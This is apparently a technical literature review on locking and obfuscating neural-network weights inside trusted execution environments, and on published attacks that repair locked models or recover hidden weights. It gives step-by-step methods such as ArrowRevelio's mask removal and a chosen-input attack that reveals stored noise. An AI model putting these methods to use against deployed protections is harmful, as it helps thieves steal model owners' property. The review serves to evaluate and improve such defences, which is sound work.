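The gain on QNLI means little because the fully fine-tuned model was a poor baseline. The task has two possible answers, and a well-trained BERT usually scores about 90%. The largest weights are also not always the best to train. On TweetEval, RoBERTa reached 72.30% when Wang and colleagues chose the 5% of weights to train from the largest 15%.

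### Tests on language models

None of these studies reports the authorised accuracy of a locked model that generates text. MaungMaung and Kiya, Iijima and Kiya, Mu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues tested image classifiers. Chen and colleagues also tested EdgePro on graphs, and an earlier version of their paper, *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (2023), lists text classification as future work.

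The closest tests use BERT and its relatives, which classify text and typically have 100 to 200 million weights. Clifford and colleagues put a sparsity lock on BERT for three tasks and found that authorised users lost no accuracy. On the sentence-pair test MRPC, the forbidden form scored 68% with 25% of its weights pruned and 32% with half of them pruned. These scores add up to 100%, which again suggests that each model gives one answer to every input, so the lower score does not show a stronger lock. Their test of OPT-2.7B measured only speed.

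Several of the designs would need a lot of storage or computation at the size of a modern language model. An ADALOC key for a model with 8 billion weights would contain about 400 million of them, or 0.8 GB in a 16-bit format. With IDEA, the owner would have to train a new copy of the whole model for each customer. EncryIP would need a code for every token instead of every class, and Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Because each code has three parts, the model would have to calculate about 384,000 scores per token instead of 128,000.

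## Can a locked model be repaired with a little training data?

A locked model that does no better than guessing can still be easy to repair. If the lock changed only a few hundred weights, the file still contains nearly all of a trained network, and a thief with a few thousand labelled images can often train it back to its original accuracy. Models are harder to repair when the lock changes every large table of weights, but some of the evidence for this comes from tests that used weak attacks.

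### Why a little training can be enough

NNSplitter cut a VGG-11's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.39% to 10.78% by changing 876 influential weights out of 28.15 million. The other 99.997% still hold what the network learned. In a fine-tuning attack, the thief continues training the locked model on labelled examples until the remaining weights make up for the damage.

In the small layer from the start of the report, the first column of weights is (3, 0.5), so the input (1, 2) gives 4. If a lock changes the 3 to −3, the same input gives −2. Training on this one example changes both weights, in proportion to the inputs they multiply, and ends at (−1.8, 2.9). These weights give the right answer for (1, 2), but the input (2, 1) now gives −0.7 instead of 6.5. Training on both examples restores (3, 0.5) exactly.

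A few thousand examples can be enough to repair a locked model, even though they are too few to determine millions of weights, because most of the weights are already right and many different sets of weights give equally good answers. Some locks are so fragile that a thief needs no data to undo them. Clifford and colleagues largely undid some of their own sparsity locks by adding random noise to the weights. They tried this because they thought a locked model might occupy only a very small region of the possible weight settings.

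### Finding the altered weights

A thief who can find the altered weights has fewer weights to repair. Clipping every weight to a narrower range, without knowing which ones were altered, never brought NNSplitter's locked models up to 50% accuracy, partly because the altered values lie within 95% of the original range.

A public base model makes the search much easier. A weight of 0.2 is unremarkable by itself, but it looks suspicious if the same weight in the public model is −0.001, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. In their attack, Zhou, Li and colleagues estimate how much the owner has rescaled each column of weights, then measure how far each weight lies from its rescaled public counterpart. They set the weights that differ most to their public values and fine-tune the resulting model on no more than 1% of the original amount of training data.

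In three runs on BERT, this step found the altered weights almost perfectly. The full attack, which first uses algebra to undo any reordering and masks, reached on average 1.45 times the black-box reference across all the obfuscation schemes tested, including NNSplitter's. An attacker with the unprotected weights reached 1.46 times. When Zhou, Li and colleagues skipped the recovery steps and fine-tuned the obfuscated weights directly, the result was worse than fine-tuning the public model. Fine-tuning alone therefore works best when most weights are still in their proper places.

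The ADALOC lock removes the largest 5% of neurons or filters, and Wang and colleagues point out that anyone can find the missing weights by looking for the zeros. A thief could fill these gaps from a public base model, but may gain little. If the owner started from that public model and fine-tuned only the key, the thief recovers just the public model, without any of the owner's fine-tuning.

### Why tests of NNSplitter disagree

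Zhou, Luo and colleagues, who designed NNSplitter, reported in 2023 that it resists fine-tuning. Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (*Phantom*, 2025) and Ahn and colleagues (*LoREnc*, May 2026) later completely repaired models locked with it.

| Test | Model | Attacker's data | Locked → repaired | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 10% of the training images | 10.78% → 48.75% | 92.39% |
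| Bai and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10% of the training images | 10.00% → 93.81% | 93.02% |
| Ahn and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,000 samples | CLIP score 0.187 → 0.267 | 0.267 |

The first two tests use the same images and the same amount of data, so the 45-point difference must come from the networks or the training. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, is a likely cause. Bai and colleagues attacked an AlexNet locked by NNSplitter and got 9.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, but 84.31% with 0.001, slightly above the original model's 84.13%. A researcher who tried only the higher rate would have concluded that the lock could not be broken.

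The 2023 result also looks weak compared with what an attacker can do without the stolen weights. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights to 59.38% accuracy with 5,000 labelled images, which is ten per cent of CIFAR-10. Zhou, Luo and colleagues' attacker did worse, although the networks differ. Their experiment does support the narrower claim that spreading the changes over many layers helps. When they put all the changes in the first layer, accuracy fell just as far, but fine-tuning easily restored it. When they instead altered the scaling and shifting numbers between layers, fine-tuning recovered 59.15%.

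Both later teams compared NNSplitter with their own designs, so they had an interest in showing that it fails. Ahn and colleagues' version of the lock was also incomplete, since 0.187 is well above the 0.118 that LoREnc produced on the same model. But Bai and colleagues started from a model at chance level and still recovered all of its original accuracy. The two results are good evidence that NNSplitter does not stop a thief who has a modest amount of data.

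### LoREnc and Stable Diffusion

LoREnc removes the largest components from each weight matrix it protects. Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion under both locks, using between 100 and 100,000 samples, and measured how well its images matched their prompts. They used each sample once, in batches of 32, so the number of samples determined the number of updates.

| Samples | Updates | NNSplitter | LoREnc |
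|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.187 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 3 or 4 | 0.240 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | About 31 | 0.267 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | About 313 | 0.267 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 3,125 | 0.251 | 0.231 |

LoREnc is clearly harder to repair with little data, probably in part because its secret is larger. NNSplitter altered 2,295 weights, while the components LoREnc removes contain about 1.7 million numbers and affect every weight in the protected tables.

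LoREnc's advantage over NNSplitter shrinks as the attacker gets more data. With 100,000 samples, the attacker regained 76% of the score that LoREnc had removed, compared with 80% for NNSplitter. The original model's score may be the wrong comparison for LoREnc's 0.231, which Ahn and colleagues describe as far below it. NNSplitter's score fell from 0.267 to 0.251 between 10,000 and 100,000 samples, so this training probably harms even an unprotected model. Fine-tuning the unprotected model in the same way would have shown the highest score the attacker could expect. If that score is about 0.251, the attacker regained 85% of the loss that could be recovered from LoREnc.

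The small-data results may also understate what an attacker could achieve. With 100 samples, the attack stopped after three or four updates, and Ahn and colleagues tried only one learning rate.

Removing more components makes repair harder. With 64 components removed from each table instead of four, training on 100,000 samples raised the score only from 0.132 to 0.187. The larger removal also slows the model more for authorised users, with the timed part running 28% slower on a phone.

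### Phantom

Bai and colleagues' design, Phantom, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small extra layers between them. They train the extra layers to make the model's answers as wrong as possible. A trusted execution environment (TEE) stores which layers are extra and discards their results, so authorised users get the original accuracy.

Phantom uses the fine-tuning attack to choose where its extra layers go. It adds one layer at each possible position in turn, trains that layer to do damage, and then tries to repair the model with 10% of the training data. The extra layers go where this repair works least well. The most widely tested version uses the best three positions.

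The table compares starting points for an attacker who has 10% of the training data and makes 150 passes through it. Each figure is the better result from two learning rates, except for training from random weights, where the paper gives only one result.

| Model and data | Original | From random weights | From a pre-trained backbone | From NNSplitter | From Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.13% | 77.26% | 83.98% | 84.31% | 10.00% |
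| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.01% | 59.38% | 85.09% | 93.00% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 72.75% | 37.33% | 59.27% | 71.98% | 1.43% |
| ResNet-18, STL-10 | 94.79% | 50.47% | 90.71% | 75.89% | 17.22% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.02% | 31.26% | 90.79% | 93.81% | 10.00% |

In Phantom's tests of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attacker's accuracy stayed between 10% and 20% at all eight learning rates, which ranged from 0.000001 to 0.9.

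However, an accuracy of exactly 10% after 150 passes suggests that the model learned nothing, perhaps because the extra layers distort the signals too much. The stolen file still contains all the original weights, so a thief who deleted the right layers would have the original model without any training. ResNet-18 is a standard design, so the extra layers should be fairly easy to spot. Even if they were not, Phantom's search allows at most six extra blocks at each of three positions. Trying every way of keeping or deleting up to 18 blocks would take at most about 262,000 tests, each on a few labelled images. Bai and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments do not include an attacker who removes layers.

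### Retraining sparsity locks

Sparsity locks make a model fail when somebody prunes a particular share of its weights. Clifford and colleagues retrained locked ResNets on CIFAR-100 with that share pruned, as a thief with unapproved hardware might. Models locked at 50% pruning regained most of their accuracy in about five passes through the data. Models locked at 5% and 25% did not regain the accuracy of an unlocked model pruned by the same amount.

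The 50% result matters most in practice, because NVIDIA's hardware for sparse models is designed to skip half of the weights. If a model is made to fail when 5% of its weights are pruned, a thief can try pruning a different share, or none, and accept that the model will run more slowly.

For BERT, retraining the locked model worked about as well as fine-tuning an ordinary BERT in the same sparse form. The locked weights therefore gave the thief no clear advantage over the public model, but they did not hinder retraining either. Five passes over the training data were enough for both models, so these tasks may be too easy to reveal a difference.

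### What is a fair comparison?

Bai and colleagues count a defence as successful if the attacker does worse than by training from random weights. This baseline is too low for their experiment, because their original models started from public ImageNet weights, which a thief could also use. The random-weight results also look unreliable. VGG-16 reached only 31.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 47.91% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and the same number of images.

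The pre-trained backbone in the table is closer to what a thief would use. It comes from an earlier defence that leaves a public model exposed and keeps the owner's additions in a TEE. Fine-tuned at the learning rate with the better average, this backbone averaged 79.25% accuracy over nine combinations of model and data. NNSplitter's locked weights, with the learning rate chosen the same way, averaged 78.5%, although the paper prints 80.26%. On average, the stolen weights gave the attacker no advantage. They raised accuracy by 13 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 15 on STL-10. But the backbone may be too strong a reference, because Bai and colleagues list it at 95.47% on CIFAR-10 before the attack, which a model trained only on ImageNet could not achieve.

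ADALOC's test has no such reference. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker up to 20% of the training data. At best, the attacker recovered an accuracy of 26.6% on CIFAR-10, 6.1% on CIFAR-100 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST, while authorised users got about 90% on each. But 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data is 10,000 images, and Bai and colleagues reached more than twice the 26.6% with half as many images, starting from random weights. ADALOC may well be hard to repair, but these results mainly show that the attack did badly. Wang and colleagues also relied on an earlier paper's analysis instead of running attacks that add new layers or use the locked model to help train another one.

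Repairing a locked model can also take much less data and computing than training it in full. Bai and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 model locked with NNSplitter using 150 passes through 5,000 images. The same number of passes through the full training set would take ten times as much data and computing. The difference is far larger for Stable Diffusion, whose original developers used hundreds of thousands of updates with about 2,000 images each. Ahn and colleagues repaired the version locked with NNSplitter in 31 updates using 1,000 samples, so the lock would hardly hinder a thief.

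*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a lock that lets people run a language model but is meant to make fine-tuning it take more data and computation. The experiment compared locked and unlocked copies fine-tuned at the same four learning rates. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best result as the unlocked model needed to match it, and it never matched the unlocked model's best. Each update was also slower relative to normal use. The extra work of training took 6.7 times as long as running the locked model, compared with 2.7 times for the unlocked one. The provider's fast code for running the locked model cannot be used for training, so an attacker has to find another way to speed up the work.

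### What is missing for large language models

None of these studies shows how much training would restore a large language model that a lock has made unusable. Ahn and colleagues locked GPT-2 and Llama 3 but fine-tuned only Stable Diffusion. Zhou, Li and colleagues attacked language models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but on classification tasks. Wang and colleagues left large language models to future work.

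The results for image classifiers may not carry over to language models, because they depend on the attacker having few labelled examples. Zhou, Luo and colleagues justify this limit by arguing that a thief with plenty of data could train a competing model instead. But a language model can learn from ordinary text without added labels, since each next word is the right answer for the words before it. Anyone can collect billions of words of text, but few can afford to train a large model on them. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. If a locked version took 15 billion tokens to repair, the thief would need about a thousandth of the original computing, and stealing the model would still be well worth it.

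A useful experiment would measure how much performance a locked model recovers with several amounts of compute, and compare the results with those of a public model of similar size fine-tuned with the same compute. It would also test several kinds of task, because a little training on ordinary prose might bring perplexity close to its original value while the model still failed at programming or in a less common language.

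## Can the original weights be recovered from obfuscated ones?

A thief who has the public base model can almost completely recover the weights hidden by most published masking schemes. These schemes alter the weights in simple patterns to limit computation in the trusted execution environment (TEE), and in 2025 and 2026 researchers found ways to exploit one pattern after another.

### Matching columns by direction

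Reordering and scaling the columns of a weight table does not change the direction of any column. ArrowMatch, the attack that Wang and colleagues published in *Game of Arrows* in 2025, exploits this in two steps:

1. For each exposed column, the attacker finds the public base model's column that points in the most similar direction. This undoes the reordering.
2. The attacker rescales each exposed column to the length of its public partner, then fine-tunes the model on less than 1% of the original amount of training data to correct the lengths.

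In the small layer from the start of the report, the exposed column is (30, 5) and the matching public column is (2.9, 0.6). Shrinking the exposed column to the public column's length gives (2.92, 0.49), which is close to the secret column, (3, 0.5).

The matching works just as well in real models. In cosine distance, a fine-tuned column was on average more than a thousand times as far from the next closest public column as from its own public counterpart. The attack put at least 99.98% of columns back in the right place, and the columns' lengths after fine-tuning were on average within 2% of the originals.

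Wang and colleagues tested five obfuscation schemes on 12 combinations of model and task. The ArrowMatch attack averaged 1.67 times the black-box reference, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who had the unprotected weights. It did less well on Food101, a set of food photographs, where the recovered models were 82–86% accurate, compared with a white-box ceiling of 91%.

Two of the schemes did more than reorder and scale. SOTER also kept 20% of the weights inside the TEE, but ArrowMatch still averaged 1.68 times the reference. TSQP trains the model to be less similar to its public base, which lowered the average only to 1.64. Wang and colleagues explain that TSQP cannot make the model much less similar to its base without reducing accuracy, because a fine-tuned model depends on what the base model learned.

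### How ArrowCloak hides directions

Wang and colleagues then designed ArrowCloak to hide the directions. It scales each column, adds a different multiple of one secret column v, and shuffles the results. If wᵢ is an original column, the exposed column is

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers. In their tests, the exposed columns pointed almost as far from their public counterparts as random columns would. ArrowMatch's average fell to 1.10 times the black-box reference.

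Even so, ArrowMatch gained a lot from the weights on some tasks. It reached 73.5%, compared with a reference of 55.3%, for BERT on film reviews, and 68.5%, compared with 51.9%, for an image model on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography, but ArrowCloak was soon broken.

### ArrowRevelio finds the shared mask

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published ArrowRevelio, which exploits the fact that ArrowCloak adds multiples of the same column v to every column. Suppose a table has the columns (3, 1, 2) and (−1, 2, 1), and v points along the third axis. If the owner adds 40 to the third number in the first column and subtracts 25 from the third number in the second, the exposed columns are (3, 1, 42) and (−1, 2, −24). They now differ mainly along the third axis, which reveals the direction of the mask. An attacker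 can then match the columns using only the first two numbers, which the mask leaves unchanged.

In a real model, v points in an arbitrary direction, so the attacker has to find it first. ArrowRevelio has four steps:

1. The attacker subtracts the average column from every exposed column and uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the columns vary most. This is almost exactly the direction of v.
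2. They remove that direction from both the exposed and the public columns.
3. They pair the remaining parts by direction, choosing the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total similarity.
4. For each pair, they estimate the scaling and the amount of mask, and undo both.

The mask is easy to find because it is so large. ArrowCloak's released code makes the mask, v, by multiplying each column by a random whole number from 0 to 4 and adding the results. In a table with 768 columns, v is typically almost 70 times as long as an ordinary column. Liu and colleagues' estimate of its direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees in the three models they checked. A much shorter mask would be harder to detect this way, but it would also change the columns' directions less, leaving them more exposed to ArrowMatch.

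ArrowRevelio needs only one exposed version of the weights and the public base model. It uses no training data or queries, so the black-box baseline for the classifiers is roughly chance level. The table compares the original models with the recovered ones.

| Model and task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, film reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
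| GPT-2, film reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

Liu and colleagues also recovered a model that outlines polyps in medical images. Its agreement with the original was 98.35%, but most of each image is probably background, which makes high agreement easy to achieve. The overlap between its outlines and the correct ones is more informative, and was 87.6%, only slightly below the original model's 89.6%.

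The evidence for image generators is weaker. Two recovered versions of Stable Diffusion had almost every column in the right place. One of them draws emojis, and in the examples shown, its pictures had the same main subject as the original model's but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds. Liu and colleagues did not compare these pictures with the public Stable Diffusion model's, so the test does not show how much of the owner's fine-tuning the attack recovered.

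### Would a more complex mask help?

ArrowCloak could add several secret columns instead of one, so the masks no longer lie along a single direction. The number of independent directions is the mask's rank. Liu and colleagues tested higher ranks on BERT with film reviews, where the masks lie in a 768-dimensional space. The table's last column shows the TEE's correction work as a share of what it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

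| Mask rank | Columns correctly placed | Agreement with original | Correction work in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Agreement of 48% is no better than chance on a task with two possible answers. But at rank 512, the trusted execution environment (TEE) does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, so masking saves no work. At rank 64, the correction takes an eighth as much arithmetic, and the thief's copy is still 90% accurate.

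A higher-rank mask hides more of each column, but the attacker can still tell where the column belongs. The attacker can't separate the original weights from the mask in the directions the mask covers, so ArrowRevelio's formula in effect fills in those directions from the public base model. The mask covers one of 768 directions at rank 1 and two thirds of them at rank 512.

The 48% figure may therefore understate what a thief could achieve. The attacker still had nearly every column in the right place, with a third of its directions containing the owner's fine-tuned values. Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who continued training from there with some labelled examples.

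### Collapse attacks all four alterations together

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, which attacks reordering, scaling, sparse masks and low-rank masks in any combination. They show that every such combination has the form

exposed weights = (W + S + L)DΠ

Here S is the sparse mask, L the low-rank mask, D the scaling and Π the reordering. This form stays the same whatever order the owner applies the alterations in. For example, scaling a table and then adding a sparse mask gives the same result as adding a different sparse mask and then scaling. Two low-rank masks add up to one mask, whose rank is at most the sum of theirs. Repeating the same four alterations therefore adds no new kind of protection.

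None of the four methods hides the columns' directions well. Reordering and scaling leave the directions unchanged. A sparse mask alters a few of the hundreds of numbers in a column, which barely turns it. A low-rank mask can turn a column a long way, but it changes only the part of the column that lies along a few directions shared by all the columns.

Collapse needs at least four differently obfuscated versions of the same weights. The attacker collects them as the TEE changes its secret, then carries out the attack in three stages.

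To align two versions, the attacker takes a group of columns from each and counts how many are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose each group has 32 columns and each version's mask has rank 2. If both groups come from the same 32 original columns, the count is 36, with 32 from the originals and two from each mask. If only 31 of the originals match, the count is 37. The attacker swaps columns and recounts until every column in one version is matched to one in the other.

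An attacker can remove the low-rank masks by using two pairs of versions of the obfuscated weights. Within a pair, two separate groups of columns share only the directions of the masks, so comparing the groups reveals those directions. The second pair has masks in other directions, so the parts of a column that are masked in one pair are visible in the other. The attacker can combine these parts to recover the whole column.

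The attacker matches the recovered columns to those of the public base model by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and estimates their lengths. The attacker then removes the sparse mask and fine-tunes the model, as in the attack on NNSplitter.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task. The table shows average accuracies.

| Protection | Alteration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
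| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.63% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reordering | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | Reordering, scaling and low-rank mask | 90.33% |
| All four alterations | (W + S + L)DΠ | 89.97% |
| None (white-box ceiling) | None | 91.11% |
| Black-box reference | Attacker does not have the weights | 62.51% |

The attacker recovered 96–98% of the gap between the black-box reference and the white-box ceiling. No result was more than three points below the ceiling. The differences between schemes are too small to rank them, since each result comes from one run. Zhou and colleagues tested only each scheme's changes to the weights, such as TSQP's scaling, without any other protection the full system might have.

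Collapse and ArrowRevelio both defeat ArrowCloak. ArrowRevelio needs only one version, but it cannot recover the part of a column that lies under the mask. Collapse can recover that part too, but it needs several versions and some labelled data.

### Why changing the secret can help a thief

Changing the secret from time to time, as many masking schemes do, can help an attacker. Suppose the TEE first exposes a column as w + 3v and later as w + 7v. Subtracting the first from the second gives 4v, which reveals the mask's direction even though the attacker doesn't know w. In practice the TEE also changes the order and lengths of the columns, so Collapse has to align the versions before subtracting them.

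The masks' simple structure causes this problem. If the TEE added a full table of random numbers, with arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, the difference between two versions would also look random. With a low-rank mask, the difference is also low-rank, and a few columns are enough to reveal it.

Collapse needs more than one version to remove a low-rank mask, so an owner could prevent this by never changing the secret. That would not protect ArrowCloak from ArrowRevelio, which needs only one version.

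The sparse mask stayed the same in all of Zhou and colleagues' tests, while the other alterations changed. If the mask changed too, its altered weights would distort the count of independent columns. Zhou and colleagues suggest repeating the count on small random sets of rows. Most sets would contain no altered weights and give the normal count, while a higher count would mean the set had at least one. They report no test of this method.

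### Mixing the columns

Zhou and colleagues' own defence adds two kinds of mixing. One replaces each pair of columns with two combinations of them. For example, the columns (3, 0.5) and (−1, 2) could become their sum, (2, 2.5), and the first plus twice the second, (1, 4.5). Neither new column points in the same direction as an original one. The other kind mixes pairs of rows, and the TEE mixes the inputs to match. Before any masking, each exposed weight therefore combines up to four original weights.

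The extra work is small compared with the existing overhead. On a prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with the new defence and 923 with ArrowCloak, which suggests that mixing takes about as long as older methods. Both are far too slow for normal use, since BERT has 12 blocks.

Collapse averaged 1.00 times the black-box reference against this defence and reached 1.31 on one task, but Zhou and colleagues had not adapted the attack to the defence. Collapse looks for individual columns that match the public model, and mixing removes them, so the unmodified attack was likely to fail. ArrowCloak also did well against ArrowMatch, the attack it was designed to stop, but then failed against attacks aimed at its mask.

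An adapted attack could probably remove a low-rank mask with a method like ArrowRevelio's, because the mask still has a low rank after mixing. Mixing only the columns would then give little protection. 768 columns form just 294,528 pairs, so a computer could quickly find which pair of public columns combines to give nearly the same direction as each exposed column. Mixing the rows as well makes this much harder, because the exposed columns no longer lie close to any such combination. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can undo both kinds of mixing together.

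GroupCover, an earlier design, mixes larger groups of columns but requires much more computation in the TEE. It groups columns by how close they are to one another. Zhou and colleagues point out that the public base model may help an attacker guess the groups, because its columns lie at similar distances. Their own design pairs columns at random, which removes that clue.

### Stored noise gives away the order

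An attack published in February 2026 does not need a public base model. It targets systems that calculate the effect of their input noise in advance to save the TEE a full multiplication. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* measured the time saved for Llama 3 8B with a 128-token prompt. The first token took 187 seconds with fresh noise, and 3.61 seconds when the TEE stored ten lists of noise and their effects in advance and mixed them in random proportions each time.

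This shortcut makes the noise predictable. Suppose the TEE stores only one list of noise and reorders each input after adding the noise. An attacker who sends an input of all zeros might receive (4, 2, 2), which shows that the noise is always a multiple of (2, 1, 1). The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and receives (6, 3, 4). Subtracting three times (2, 1, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1), so the TEE must have moved the first number to third place.

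With ten stored lists, the attacker first sends zeros just over ten times to learn every direction the noise can take. They then send a 1 in each position in turn and see where it ends up. For Llama 3 8B, this takes about 14,300 requests per layer. The attack failed completely with fewer than ten samples of noise and always succeeded with ten or more.

The experiment used a system like TransLinkGuard, which hides the weights only by reordering them. An attacker who learns the order can recover the exact original weights. The reconstructed Llama 3 8B scored 82.34% on school maths problems, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

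Finding the secret order for one layer took 6.2 minutes for the 8-billion-weight model and 101 minutes for a version of Llama with 405 billion weights. At those rates, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours, and all 126 layers of the larger one would take about nine days. The program used only one processor thread and could be made faster.

Storing more noise only delays the attack, because the attack time grows in proportion to the number of stored lists. A TEE with 128 MB of protected memory can hold at most 56 lists per layer for Llama 3 8B. Randomly selecting from the lists each time also fails, because the attacker only has to collect more samples.

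These results come from a simulation of the protocol and assume that the system stores its noise. The attacker also has to choose the inputs that reach the TEE, whereas the studies of ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse assume an attacker who follows the protocol and only watches. Someone who owns the device could realistically choose those inputs, because the GPU computes them. SOTER and TSQP try to detect tampering on the GPU by mixing hidden test inputs with the real ones. The same paper shows that if those tests also come from a small stored set, an attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

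### MirageNet

*MirageNet*, from January 2026, describes a defence called ConvShatter for image networks built from filters. It splits each filter Wᵢ into an exposed remainder Bᵢ and a secret mixture of helper filters P₁ to P_K:

Wᵢ = Bᵢ + c₁P₁ + … + c_K P_K

The GPU applies the remainders, the helpers and some decoy filters, all in a secret order. The TEE uses the numbers c₁ to c_K and the identities of the decoys to reconstruct the correct results. The protected models had the same accuracy as the originals, to two decimal places, in all 12 combinations of model and data. In tests with AlexNet, the system processed images about 70% as fast as it did without the obfuscation.

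Using known attacks, a thief reached only 0.56 times the black-box reference against ConvShatter, compared with 1.14 times against GroupCover and 2.60 times against an unprotected model. The 0.56 should count as 1, so these attacks gained nothing over black-box access, but they were not designed for ConvShatter.

ConvShatter's published algorithm leaves a pattern of its own. To save work, it uses the same numbers c₁ to c_K for every filter in a layer, so it subtracts the same mixture from all of them. If an attacker subtracts one exposed remainder from another, the mixture cancels out:

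B₁ − B₂ = W₁ − W₂

An attacker can therefore see the differences between the original filters. The attacker would still have to identify the decoys and work out the order of the filters and their input channels, but could compare these differences with those in the public base model. *MirageNet* includes no test of this attack.

ConvShatter also calculates the effect of its input noise in advance, so it may be vulnerable to an attack like the one published the following month. The paper is unfinished, and its abstract still has a placeholder beside the figure for reduced overhead. Its results are therefore only weak evidence that the design is secure.

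### How far the attacks reach

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all depend on having the right public base model. When Liu and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2 using a different model with the same architecture, ArrowRevelio placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly. The recovered model was 51.8% accurate on film reviews, about the same as guessing.

A thief can usually tell whether they have the right base model. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between each column's best and second-best matches. The gap averaged 0.80 with the correct model and 0.01 with the wrong one, so a thief can download several candidates and keep the one with the clearest matches.

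Heavier fine-tuning might make the attacks less effective, because it moves the weights further from the public ones. Liu and colleagues trained their text classifiers for only three passes through the data. Continuing to train a base model on billions of words might leave its weights a weaker match for the public ones, but none of the three studies tested this.

Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also tested only small models, with up to about 1.5 billion weights. All the tests used classification tasks, so the results do not show how well a recovered language model would generate text.

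Larger models may not be much safer. Liu and colleagues predict that ArrowCloak's mask becomes easier to find as the tables get wider. The attack, ArrowRevelio, takes longer on wider tables because the time needed to pair the columns grows with the cube of their number. It took 11.5 seconds for BERT, whose basic width is 768. A model with the same number of tables and a width of 4,096 would take about 150 times as long, which is still only about half an hour.

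If a model was trained from scratch, an attacker has no public base model to compare with the obfuscated weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple reordering and scaling may be enough to protect such a model. Collapse could still align several versions of the weights and remove a low-rank mask, since neither step uses the base model, but the attacker would not know the columns' original order or lengths. The attack on stored noise can reveal the order without a base model, so the model's owner would need to use fresh noise for every input.

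## Can the unauthorised user's performance be bounded in advance?

If an owner encrypts every weight with a secure cipher and keeps the key secret, a thief who has the encrypted file can do practically no better than one who does not. Most methods that need less computation offer no such guarantee. Some have proofs, but these cover only part of what the attacker sees or contain errors.

A bound has to hold for every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Even a very thorough experiment can't establish this. ArrowCloak held the ArrowMatch attack to 1.10 times the black-box reference, but a year later Collapse recovered nearly all of the original accuracy from the same scheme. Zhou and colleagues define security as such a bound. The attacker sees a stated number of obfuscated versions, has a stated number of labelled examples, and may use any method whose running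 time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The attacker wins by coming within a threshold δ of the original accuracy. Zhou and colleagues do not prove that their defence meets this definition.

### What full encryption guarantees

Cryptographers judge a cipher by a guessing game. A tester chooses a message, receives either its encryption or a random string of the same length, and must say which. The tester's advantage is the probability of answering "encrypted" when the string is encrypted, minus the probability of the same answer when it is random. A cipher is secure if no tester with a realistic amount of computing power has an advantage above some tiny number ε. Nobody has proved that AES is secure in this sense, but decades of failed attempts to break it support the assumption.

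Suppose a thief had a method that produced a better copy of a model from the encrypted file than from random bits. A tester could use that method to win the game:

1. The tester chooses a model's weights as the message and receives the string.
2. The tester runs the thief's method on the string. If the method needs to query the working model, the tester can answer, because the tester knows the weights.
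3. The tester shows the finished copy one labelled test example, and answers "encrypted" if the copy gets it right and "random" if it does not.

The tester answers "encrypted" with a probability equal to the copy's average accuracy. The advantage is therefore the accuracy gained from having the real file, which cannot exceed ε. Anyone can generate random bits, so a thief without the file could do just as well with the random string. This gives

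recovered accuracy ≤ best black-box reference + ε

In the invented example of the ten-class image model, the black-box reference is 62%. A method that used the encrypted file to reach 88% would give the tester an advantage of 26 percentage points, which would mean the cipher was broken. If ε is one in a trillion, the file can add at most 0.0000000001 percentage points.

The bound assumes that both thieves know the model's size and architecture, which a file format such as CryptoTensors leaves readable. It also assumes that the key does not leak and that the thief has limited computing power, since a thief with unlimited computing power could try every key.

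An owner cannot use the bound to predict what accuracy a thief will reach, because the reference in the formula is the best possible black-box attack, which may be much better than any attack researchers have tried. When Jagielski and colleagues changed the training method in their CIFAR-10 test, the same 250 queries gave 88% accuracy instead of 53%. A better public model would also raise the reference, even if the cipher had no weakness.

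### Why the proof fails for selective encryption

If an owner encrypts only 20% of the weights, the same argument shows that the encrypted part is no more useful to a thief than random bits. It does not limit what the thief can do with the other 80%, because nobody could generate those weights without the model. The bound becomes

recovered accuracy ≤ best accuracy achievable from the visible weights + ε

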